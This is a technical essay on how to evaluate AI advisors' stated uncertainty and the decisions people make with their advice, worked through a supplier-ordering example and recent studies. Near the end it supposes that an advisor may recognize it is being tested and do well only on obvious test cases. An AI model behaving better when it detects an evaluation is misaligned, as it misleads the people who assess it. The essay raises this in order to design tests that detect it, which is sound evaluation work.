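| Two orders | Surely 55% | Either 30% or 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 0.3025 | 0.365 |
| One on time, one late | 0.495 | 0.37 |
| Both late | 0.2025 | 0.265 |

If a supplier's on-time rate is certain to be 55%, the chance that two orders from that supplier both arrive on time is 0.55² = 0.3025. If the rate is equally likely to be 30% or 80%, the chance is ½ × 0.30² + ½ × 0.80² = 0.365. The difference, 0.0625, is again the epistemic variance. An evaluator with two orders from each of about 125 new suppliers would have about an 80% chance of telling the two beliefs apart by counting the suppliers with one on-time and one late delivery.

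Ordinary scoring rules become useful again if the evaluator shows the advisor the first result and then scores its forecast of the second. Suppose half of the suppliers deliver 30% of orders and half deliver 80%. An advisor that stays at 55% scores 0.2475 on average on the second order, where lower is better, and one that moves to 66% after a delivery or 41% after a failure scores 0.2317. If every supplier delivers exactly 55%, the advisor that moves does worse, at 0.2633. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) reach the related conclusion that paying for predictions can separate experts from non-experts when expertise is the ability to acquire information and refine one's beliefs.

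The two orders must be independent for any given long-run rate of the supplier. One version of A delivers 90% of orders on time in good weather and 30% in bad, and the weather is good half the time. Two orders placed with it on the same day would both arrive on time with probability 0.45, compared with 0.36 if they were independent. An evaluator would mistake the gap of 0.09 for uncertainty about A's long-run rate, when it comes from the shared weather. Spacing the orders out would help if the supplier doesn't change in the meantime.

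### Training a model on pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They show a model two independent answers to each question and let it look at one while it predicts the other. A model that already knows the odds gains nothing from looking, so the amount it gains reveals what it didn't know. For B,

epistemic variance = 0.55 × (0.6636 − 0.55) = 0.0625

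where 0.6636 is the chance that the second order is on time given that the first was. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's forecasts of pairs are calibrated, the variance it implies is correct on average over the cases that the model treats alike. Asking an advisor how one punctual delivery would change its estimate can therefore do more than separate B from the supplier with the 55% record. The answer gives the right variance, as long as the advisor's forecasts of real pairs are calibrated.

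The proof also provides error margins for individual cases, but they are wide. At most 5% of cases can have a true rate further from the forecast than √(variance ÷ 0.05). For B, this margin is 1.12, which excludes no possible rate because rates lie between 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the margin is about 4.5 points.

The researchers tested the method on small, sometimes ambiguous photographs. More than 50 people had labeled each one, so the true share of people choosing each label was nearly known. The researchers also made a harder version of the test by scrambling the middle of each picture and adding extra classes. An accurate estimate of epistemic variance should match the model's actual squared error.

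| Method | Stated variance | Actual error | Stated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network adapted for uncertainty | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks' error nearly tripled on the harder task, but they disagreed no more than on the easier one because they were making the same mistakes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this shared error in language models predicting the next piece of text. Their fitted curves for the Qwen family imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the disagreement between models by about 24% and the shared error by about 47%. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of what larger models don't know, though never all of it. Only the figure for shared error depends on an estimate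 of how predictable text could possibly be.

Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. When they used the model's pair predictions to discard doubtful answers, fewer false statements remained than with other common filters. But some of the confidence values were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and the largest came from malformed answers. Predicting pairs of whole sentences is much harder than predicting pairs of deliveries. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends the method to continuous quantities, which would include delivery times, and proves that a model trained on only one outcome per case can learn the total uncertainty but not the split.

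### When two outcomes are too few

The probabilities of the possible results of two orders depend only on the average and variance of the possible on-time rates. Suppose a supplier has a 20% chance of delivering only 5% of orders on time and an 80% chance of delivering 67.5%. The average is 55% and the epistemic variance is 0.0625, so every entry in the table of two orders is the same as for B. But perfect information about this supplier is worth 0.06 units per order to the buyer, compared with 0.10 for B. Three orders would distinguish the two cases, because the chance that all three arrive on time is 27% for B and 25% for the other supplier. An evaluator would need very many suppliers to detect a gap that small.

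*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what each further outcome adds. A predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if, among the cases where it gives "30% or 80% with even odds", half really have a rate of 30% and half 80%. With k outcomes per case, an evaluator can check this approximately, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two outcomes are enough for the variance split, but the entropy split needs more. In a test on the same photographs, estimates of outcome variability became more accurate with more labels per picture, with a clear gain beyond two.

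Their guarantee makes no assumption about how the real rates are distributed, a considerable advantage over methods that rely on a correct prior. But like Johnson and colleagues' result, it holds only on average over the cases the predictor can't tell apart. It also requires several independent outcomes per case. Ahdritz and colleagues note that this rules out health outcomes, which happen once per patient.

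### How firmly language models hold an estimate

Advisors built on language models rarely output a distribution of rates, but evaluators can still measure how much evidence an estimate seems to rest on. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Answer, Different Future*, using nine open models and a simulated coin. They gave each model some tosses, asked for its estimate, added 16 new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. They then calculated how many new tosses would count as much as the old belief. With exact Bayesian updating, a belief based on 64 tosses counts as much as 64 new ones.

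When the models saw the 64 tosses one by one, they were as certain as 20 to 53 tosses would justify, depending on the model. When they saw only a summary of the counts, which contains the same evidence, the range was 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. Having the models write out the counts before answering largely fixed the problem, narrowing the range to 58 to 67 in either format. The models also followed the written count when it was wrong.

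The weight matters to a buyer as soon as new evidence arrives. If an advisor's 60% for A carries the weight of 64 orders, one late delivery should lower it by about 1 percentage point. If it carries the weight of only 9, the same delivery lowers it by 5 or 6 points, and the buyer may drop a good supplier for no reason. Many AI systems keep summaries of earlier material instead of the full record, so the format could easily change without the user noticing.

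This test works because there is an exact right answer for a coin. Nobody can say how many orders a trade reputation or a customer's remark should count as, so an evaluator could show that an advisor treats the same evidence inconsistently, but often couldn't show which treatment is correct.

### When a decision happens only once

A buyer who will order from B only once will see only one outcome, so the evaluator can pool B with similar suppliers that have each delivered at least twice. This tests the advisor's stated uncertainty about new suppliers in general. It can't show whether B is typical, and it can hide errors that cancel out. If 70% of new suppliers are good in one trade and 30% in another, an advisor that estimates 50% for both will pass if the evaluator pools equal numbers from each trade, but fail if the evaluator tests the trades separately.

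Pooling is harder for the 63-year-old's pension decision. Two retirees with the same age, savings and health could serve as a pair, but they would only test whether the advisor knows the average result for people like her, not how much it had missed by failing to ask about her spouse.

Simulated worlds avoid the shortage of outcomes. An evaluator can invent thousands of suppliers, give the advisor a short record for each and compare its stated uncertainty with the true rates, as Li and colleagues did with coins. But the evaluator decides what the simulated world contains. If all the invented suppliers deliver either 30% or 80% on time, an advisor that never considers a rate of 10% can still get a perfect result.

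The remaining check compares the advisor's estimates before and after evidence arrives, and it doesn't require the true rate. It relies on the *martingale property*, economists' term for the rule that a rational advisor's posterior beliefs average to its prior. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for this property by checking whether a model's earlier belief predicts the direction of its next change. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same condition to a model's own successive answers, which should not shift its belief systematically.

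The size of the changes also helps test the stated uncertainty. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a result by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin that, for a Bayesian, the expected squared movement of a belief equals the expected fall in its uncertainty. An advisor that gives B a 30% chance of being good should move to 53% after a punctual order and 11% after a late one. Its average squared movement and the average fall in its uncertainty, p(1 − p), are then both 0.045, with uncertainty falling from 0.21 to an average of 0.165. If it instead jumped to 80% after a punctual order, its average squared movement would be 0.133 but its uncertainty would fall by only 0.085 on average, so it would be overreacting.

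In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on five leading models that chose experiments in biology and chemistry, using seven sets of known results. All the models overreacted to new data, most of all in the first round. This happened whether or not the prompt included the chemical details, so a lack of subject knowledge doesn't fully explain it. However, the researchers had to infer the models' beliefs, partly by having another language model read their reasoning.

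Such readings contain errors, and the errors can look like overreaction. Suppose an advisor's belief stays at 55% but the evaluator's readings vary at random between 50% and 60%. A low reading will usually be followed by a higher one and a high reading by a lower one, as if the advisor kept overshooting and correcting itself. Akke and colleagues found that these errors would make even a perfectly rational agent seem to overreact in the earlier versions of both tests. They still found overreaction after correcting for this.

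An advisor can also pass these tests without knowing anything. If it is certain that B's on-time rate is 55% and never changes its mind, its estimate doesn't move and its uncertainty doesn't fall, so the two match. The tests only check whether an advisor's changes of mind fit its stated uncertainty, so someone still has to order from B more than once to find out whether that certainty was justified.

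## Testing whether the advice leads to better decisions

An advisor can describe its uncertainty about B correctly and still leave buyers no better off, so evaluators also have to judge the decisions people make with its advice. They can't judge a decision by a single result. Suppose one buyer follows the advice to order once from A, and another ignores it and orders from B. In 22% of cases (0.40 × 0.55), A delivers late and B on time, so the buyer who followed the advice does worse. The reverse happens only a little more often, in 27% of cases. An evaluator who looked only at deliveries would need about 1,500 orders from A, and as many from new suppliers like B, to have a good chance of showing that A was the better choice.

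Good advice about a longer series of orders can look even worse afterwards. Over ten orders, trying B once and then committing brings 6.265 units on average, compared with 6 from A alone. The average is 7.64 units if B is good and 4.89 if B is poor. Half of the buyers who take this advice will get a poor B and would have done better with A, though none of them could have known that at the start.

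Evaluators can avoid both kinds of luck by scoring a decision by its expected value, given what anyone could have known when the buyer made it. By that standard, a single order from B loses 0.05 units even if the goods arrive on time. Evaluators can't calculate expected values from the advisor's beliefs, because an advisor with badly mistaken beliefs would still score well. In an experiment, researchers set the odds, so they can calculate the values exactly. In ordinary use, evaluators have to estimate the odds from many similar cases, and any error in those estimates carries over into the score.

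### Comparing people with an ideal user

A score also needs something to compare it with. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, propose three figures for experiments with charts, and the same figures work for advice. The *rational baseline* is what an ideal user would achieve without seeing the chart, knowing only how often each kind of case occurs. The *rational benchmark* is what the same user would achieve with the chart. The *behavioral score* is what real people achieve with it. The share of the possible gain that people obtain is then

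(behavioral score − baseline) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In their example, someone decides whether to salt a parking lot. The expected low is always 5°C, but the standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5°C, so the chance of frost ranges from under 1% to about 16%. Failing to salt before a frost loses 100 points, and salting needlessly loses 10. Without a forecast, the ideal user never salts and loses 7.96 points on average. With a chart that shows the spread, the ideal user salts only when the standard deviation is 4 or 5°C and loses 5.69 on average, so the chart is worth at most 2.27 points. A chart of the expected low alone is worth nothing, because it looks the same every time.

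The ten supplier orders give a similar scale.

| Plan for ten orders | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Always use A | 6.0 |
| Try B once, then commit | 6.265 |
| Try B and keep tracking its deliveries | 6.463 |
| Know B's rate from the start | 7.0 |

Suppose buyers without an advisor know nothing useful about B and always use A. Their score of 6.0 is the baseline, and 6.265 is the benchmark for the advice to try B once. If 40% of buyers follow that advice and the rest stay with A, all buyers together average 6.106 units and get 40% of the possible gain.

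The figure of 7.0 is a poor standard for judging the advice, because nobody knows B's rate at the start. Against that figure, even a buyer who follows the advice perfectly has a regret of 0.735 units. The best possible plan would still leave 0.537 of this, and only 0.198 comes from committing after one order instead of tracking B.

Wu and colleagues' baseline is more demanding than "always use A". If every new supplier were like B, an ideal user who knew this would try the new supplier without advice, so the advice would add nothing. An experiment can measure the value of advice only if the cases differ in a way buyers can't see for themselves. For example, half of the buyers could face B and half could face the supplier with the long 55% record, without knowing which they had. If buyers must also settle on one supplier after the first order, trying the new supplier brings 5.98 units on average,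 so an ideal user without advice stays with A, which brings 6.0. An advisor that identified the new supplier would raise the ideal user's average to about 6.13.

### How much the displays added

Leaving out the baseline can make a display look better than it is. In the bus experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people shown 50 dots reached 97% of the best possible payoff by the last trial. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left at the best fixed time would reach 92%, 90% or 96%, depending on the version of the task. A score of 97% could therefore mean that people obtained anywhere from 17% to 70% of what the display could add to that baseline.

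The participants also had little reason to look at the display, because using it perfectly would have raised their expected pay by only 2% to 7%. When Wu and colleagues reanalyzed the choices over all 40 trials, the dotplot was no longer clearly ahead, and short text displays did best. Their ranking isn't final either, because they used a different statistical model and couldn't reproduce the original payoffs exactly. But the experiment supports dotplots less strongly than it first appeared to.

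They also separate two reasons why people fall short. *Belief loss* arises when people respond in the same way to cases that call for different choices. Buyers who order from A whatever the advisor tells them have only this loss. *Optimization loss* arises when people respond differently to different cases but choose badly. An example with no belief loss is a group of buyers who always do the opposite of good advice, since anyone watching them could recover the advice by reversing their choices. In the bus experiment, most displays conveyed more than 60% of the available information, and much of the loss came from how people used it.

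In the sports-team experiment by Kale and colleagues, people's purchases came fairly close to the benchmark, but the probabilities they stated did not. After a statistical correction, those probabilities would have supported much better decisions. People had evidently learned more from the charts than they could express as a probability. A survey that measures only the on-time rate buyers expect from B could therefore underestimate what they understood.

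### What advice adds to a person's own information

Users often know something before they consult an advisor, so the advisor's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it can help them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, consider people who first answer a question themselves and then see an AI's answer. The baseline is the better of always keeping one's own answer and always taking the AI's. The benchmark is choosing the answer more likely to be right in each case.

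People can fall short by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these errors, the researchers calculate what an ideal user would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as real people did. Suppose an advisor tells every buyer to try B, but only the half with ten orders to place should follow the advice, and the half with one order should not. If only the buyers with one order follow it, every buyer makes the wrong decision even though the overall rate of reliance is right.

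The researchers applied this to an earlier experiment with questions from the US law school admission test. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their results only slightly. Most of the harm came from following it on the wrong questions, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed that. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than people that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from the people's answers, so the experiment could hardly show people and AI doing better together.

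In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) directly measure what AI predictions add. They estimate the best score achievable from people's answers alone, then the best score achievable from those answers and the AI's predictions together. The difference is what the AI adds for these particular people.

The researchers tested the measure with 421 people who guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised each guess after seeing an AI's prediction. The two AI models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so people couldn't interpret them, while the other used only facts people could understand. By this measure, the first model could remove 4.6 percentage points of error beyond what people's own guesses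 allowed, and the second only 2.0.

The actual benefits were much closer together. People's average error fell by 6.24 points with the first model and 5.96 with the second, and the margins of error overlapped. These reductions can exceed the potential ones because the potential ones are measured from people's guesses after a statistical correction. With the first model, error fell by 6.94 points when the display also highlighted the features behind the model's extra information, compared with 5.96 when people saw no explanation. Because the researchers had built the extra information into the task, this shows that the method can work but doesn't show how often real advisors have such information to offer.

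In a reanalysis of data on deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only 30%, less than half of what they would have had by copying the AI.

Advice can leave people worse off. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) expresses the benefit of advice as the value of its new information under ideal use, minus the harm from the person's misuse of it. This holds for squared error and some related measures of loss. The paper studies misuse through double counting, in which people treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own evidence although both rest partly on the same facts.

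In this model, the *precision* of information is one divided by its variance. Suppose a person's prior and own evidence each have a precision of 1, the AI's estimate has a precision of 0.5, and the person already knows three quarters of what the AI knows. Alone, the person has an average squared error of 0.50. Ideal use of the AI would reduce this to 0.489, but counting the shared information twice raises it to 0.52. More generally, if over half of the AI's information is already familiar, a weak AI makes a person who double counts worse off, and the AI must be considerably stronger to help.

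A buyer could easily count the same evidence twice. If B initially has only a 30% chance of being good, A remains the better choice for a single order after one punctual delivery from B, but B becomes the better choice after two. A buyer who hears about one such delivery from a customer, then reads a favorable estimate based on the same report, may treat them as separate evidence, order from B and lose 0.033 units on average. An advisor can help prevent this by naming the evidence behind its estimate. However, the model is theoretical and does not estimate how many users would count the report twice.

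### When more information makes a decision worse

Double counting is one of many ways to misuse information. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, give a more general account of someone who gathers data for another person to act on. That other person may follow any fixed rule, sensible or not. The expected loss then has two parts:

loss when the other person acts = loss under ideal use + cost of imperfect use

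The second part is never negative and depends on which data the other person receives. New evidence can lower the first part and raise the second by a larger amount.

A buyer with a single order rejects any supplier labeled "uncertain". The advisor applies that label when the standard deviation of its beliefs about a supplier's rate exceeds 15 percentage points. If the advisor is 95% sure that B is good, B's expected rate is 77.5%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. B therefore isn't labeled "uncertain", and the buyer rightly orders from B.

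Now the advisor checks with one of B's customers. There is a 22.5% chance that the customer reports a late delivery. If that happens, B's expected rate falls to 72% and the standard deviation rises to 18 points. B is still much better than A, but it now carries the label, so the buyer orders from A. Checking therefore lowers the buyer's average result from 0.775 to 0.7475 units. An ideal user would have ordered from B whatever the customer said, so the whole loss of 0.0275 units comes from imperfect use.

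Iqbal and Rainforth prove exactly when evidence can raise the average loss, for a finite list of possible truths and a decision rule that depends only on the resulting beliefs. The buyer's expected loss can be graphed against the probability that B is good. Evidence moves that probability up or down, and the possible new values average to the old one. If the graph never dips below a straight line between any two of its points, evidence can't raise the average loss. The graph for an ideal user always has this shape. For the buyer who obeys the label, the loss jumps up where the label appears, so evidence that might push the probability past that point can raise the average loss.

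Simulations compared data collection designed for an ideal user with data collection designed for the rule a user would actually apply. In one, a manufacturer tested parts of a batch before a skeptical consumer decided whether to accept it. The consumer was suspicious of four of the 16 sections and would accept the batch only if at least 80% sure it was good. When the testing program stopped once the manufacturer's own decision was clear, the consumer accepted fewer than 1% of batches. The average loss was 0.65, worse than the 0.52 from random testing. A program designed around the consumer's rule concentrated on the suspect sections and reduced the loss to 0.27.

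An advisor that has resolved its own doubts about B may likewise leave a wary buyer unconvinced. It might help more by investigating whatever worries that buyer, but it would have to know the buyer's decision rule. Iqbal and Rainforth warn that a design suited to one rule can do badly under another, and they specified the rules that their simulated decision-makers followed.

Hiding uncertainty from people who overreact to it would deprive other buyers of what they need to choose well, and it would remove a protection. On average, evidence doesn't hurt a buyer who reasons correctly, and Iqbal and Rainforth explain that this holds even if the person who chose which data to collect has other aims. The guarantee fails if that person reports only part of the data. For the buyer who obeys the label, it would be better to first try adding what the label means for the decision: "B is less certain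 than before, but still the better choice for one order."

### A test that varies three things separately

A more direct test, proposed here and based on the definitions in the supplier example, would check whether an advisor keeps expected value and epistemic uncertainty apart. It resembles the "horizon task" that psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues published in 2014, which varied how much people knew about two options and how many choices they had left.

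The advisor compares A, which is known to deliver 60% of orders on time, to a new supplier in twelve cases. The new supplier's expected on-time rate is 40%, 55% or 65%. The evaluator describes the new supplier either as having a long record of exactly that rate, or as equally likely to be 25 points above or below it. The buyer places either one order or ten, one at a time. In each case, the advisor states what share of the new supplier's orders it expects to arrive on time and recommends a supplier for the first order.

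The stated rate should depend only on the first of these three things. If it falls when the evidence is thin, the advisor is lowering its estimate because it is uncertain. If it rises with the number of orders, the advisor is adding the value of learning to its estimate. The recommendation should change with the number of orders in only one pair of cases, where the new supplier is B. A supplier with an expected rate of 65% is the better first choice whether the buyer places one order or ten. One with an expected rate of 40% isn't worth trying even if its true rate might be 65%, because the buyer expects to lose 0.20 units on the first order and can't expect to recover that in the other nine.

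The next table shows how five kinds of advisor would handle B. The first figure in each pair is for one order and the second for ten. Value lost is measured against ordering from A in the one-order case, and against trying B once and then committing in the ten-order case.

| How the advisor works | Stated rate for B | First order | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rate and the value of a trial separate | 55%, 55% | A, B | 0, 0 |
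| Considers only expected value | 55%, 55% | A, A | 0, 0.265 |
| Adds one standard deviation | 80%, 80% | B, B | 0.05, 0 |
| Deducts 5 points for thin evidence | 50%, 50% | A, A | 0, 0.265 |
| Adds the value of learning to the rate | 55%, 86.5% | A, B | 0, 0 |

The last advisor gets both recommendations right, so an evaluator who checked only the buyer's results would give it a perfect score. But it tells a buyer with ten orders to expect B to deliver 86.5% of them on time, when B can't deliver more than 80% on time. The advisors in the second and fourth rows make the same recommendations and differ only in the rates they state.

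The second stage would test people acting as buyers. Some would be offered B and others the supplier with the long 55% record. Each would have either one order or ten to place, and would read the advisor's account before choosing. The evaluator would record the rate each buyer expects and their first order, then score the order by its expected value. Both measures are needed because people may do better on one than the other. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, people did better at stating probabilities than at deciding, the reverse of the sports-team result. If the advice works, having ten orders instead of one should make buyers much more willing to try B, but no more willing to try the supplier with the long record. Reliably detecting a 20-point difference between those two effects would take about 200 people in each of the four groups.

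### Weak points of the test

An overall score would hide a failure to account for uncertainty, because an advisor that always ranked by expected value would still get eleven of the twelve recommendations right. Hullman makes the same point about charts in *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*. If people only have to say which of two buses will come first, the expected times are enough, so the task can't show whether displaying uncertainty helps. The evaluator should therefore include many cases like B, with different rates and horizons, and report the two kinds of error separately.

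When deliveries are either on time or late, the evaluator also can't change epistemic uncertainty alone. B and the supplier with the 55% record have the same total variance, so B's extra epistemic uncertainty comes with less outcome variability. An advisor that responded only to outcome variability might therefore seem to respond to lack of knowledge. The evaluator could vary epistemic uncertainty and outcome variability independently by using outcomes on a scale, such as the profit from each order.

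The evaluator also has to ask specifically what share of B's orders will arrive on time. "How good is B for me?" could refer to that share, which shouldn't depend on the horizon, or to the total a buyer can expect from ten orders, which should.

Giving the advisor exact odds makes the cases artificial in a more serious way. A real advisor has to form its own prior, and one that does this very badly could still pass the test. The evaluator could supply delivery records instead, but a short record with 55% of orders on time justifies an expected rate of 55% only if the prior average is also 55%. Otherwise the advisor should move its estimate toward the prior average, and the evaluator could mistake this correct adjustment for a penalty for uncertainty.

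An advisor might also recognize that it is being tested. Two suppliers with round percentages look like a textbook problem, which a language model may solve correctly even if it gives careless advice in ordinary conversation. The evaluator could disguise the cases as requests about caterers, plumbers or software, and let the advisor infer the horizon from the story. For example, a couple planning a wedding needs a caterer once, while an office manager may order lunch every week. If the advisor does well on the obvious version and badly on the disguised one, the disguised result probably better predicts the quality of its everyday advice.

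A realistic story brings in other considerations. A late caterer does more harm at a wedding than at an office event, so an advisor could have good reasons, unrelated to the horizon, to treat the two requests differently. The more natural the cases become, the harder it is for the evaluator to be sure which answer is right. It would help to use both versions, the plain one to check the advisor's reasoning and the disguised one to check whether the advisor applies that reasoning when the request doesn't look like a test.
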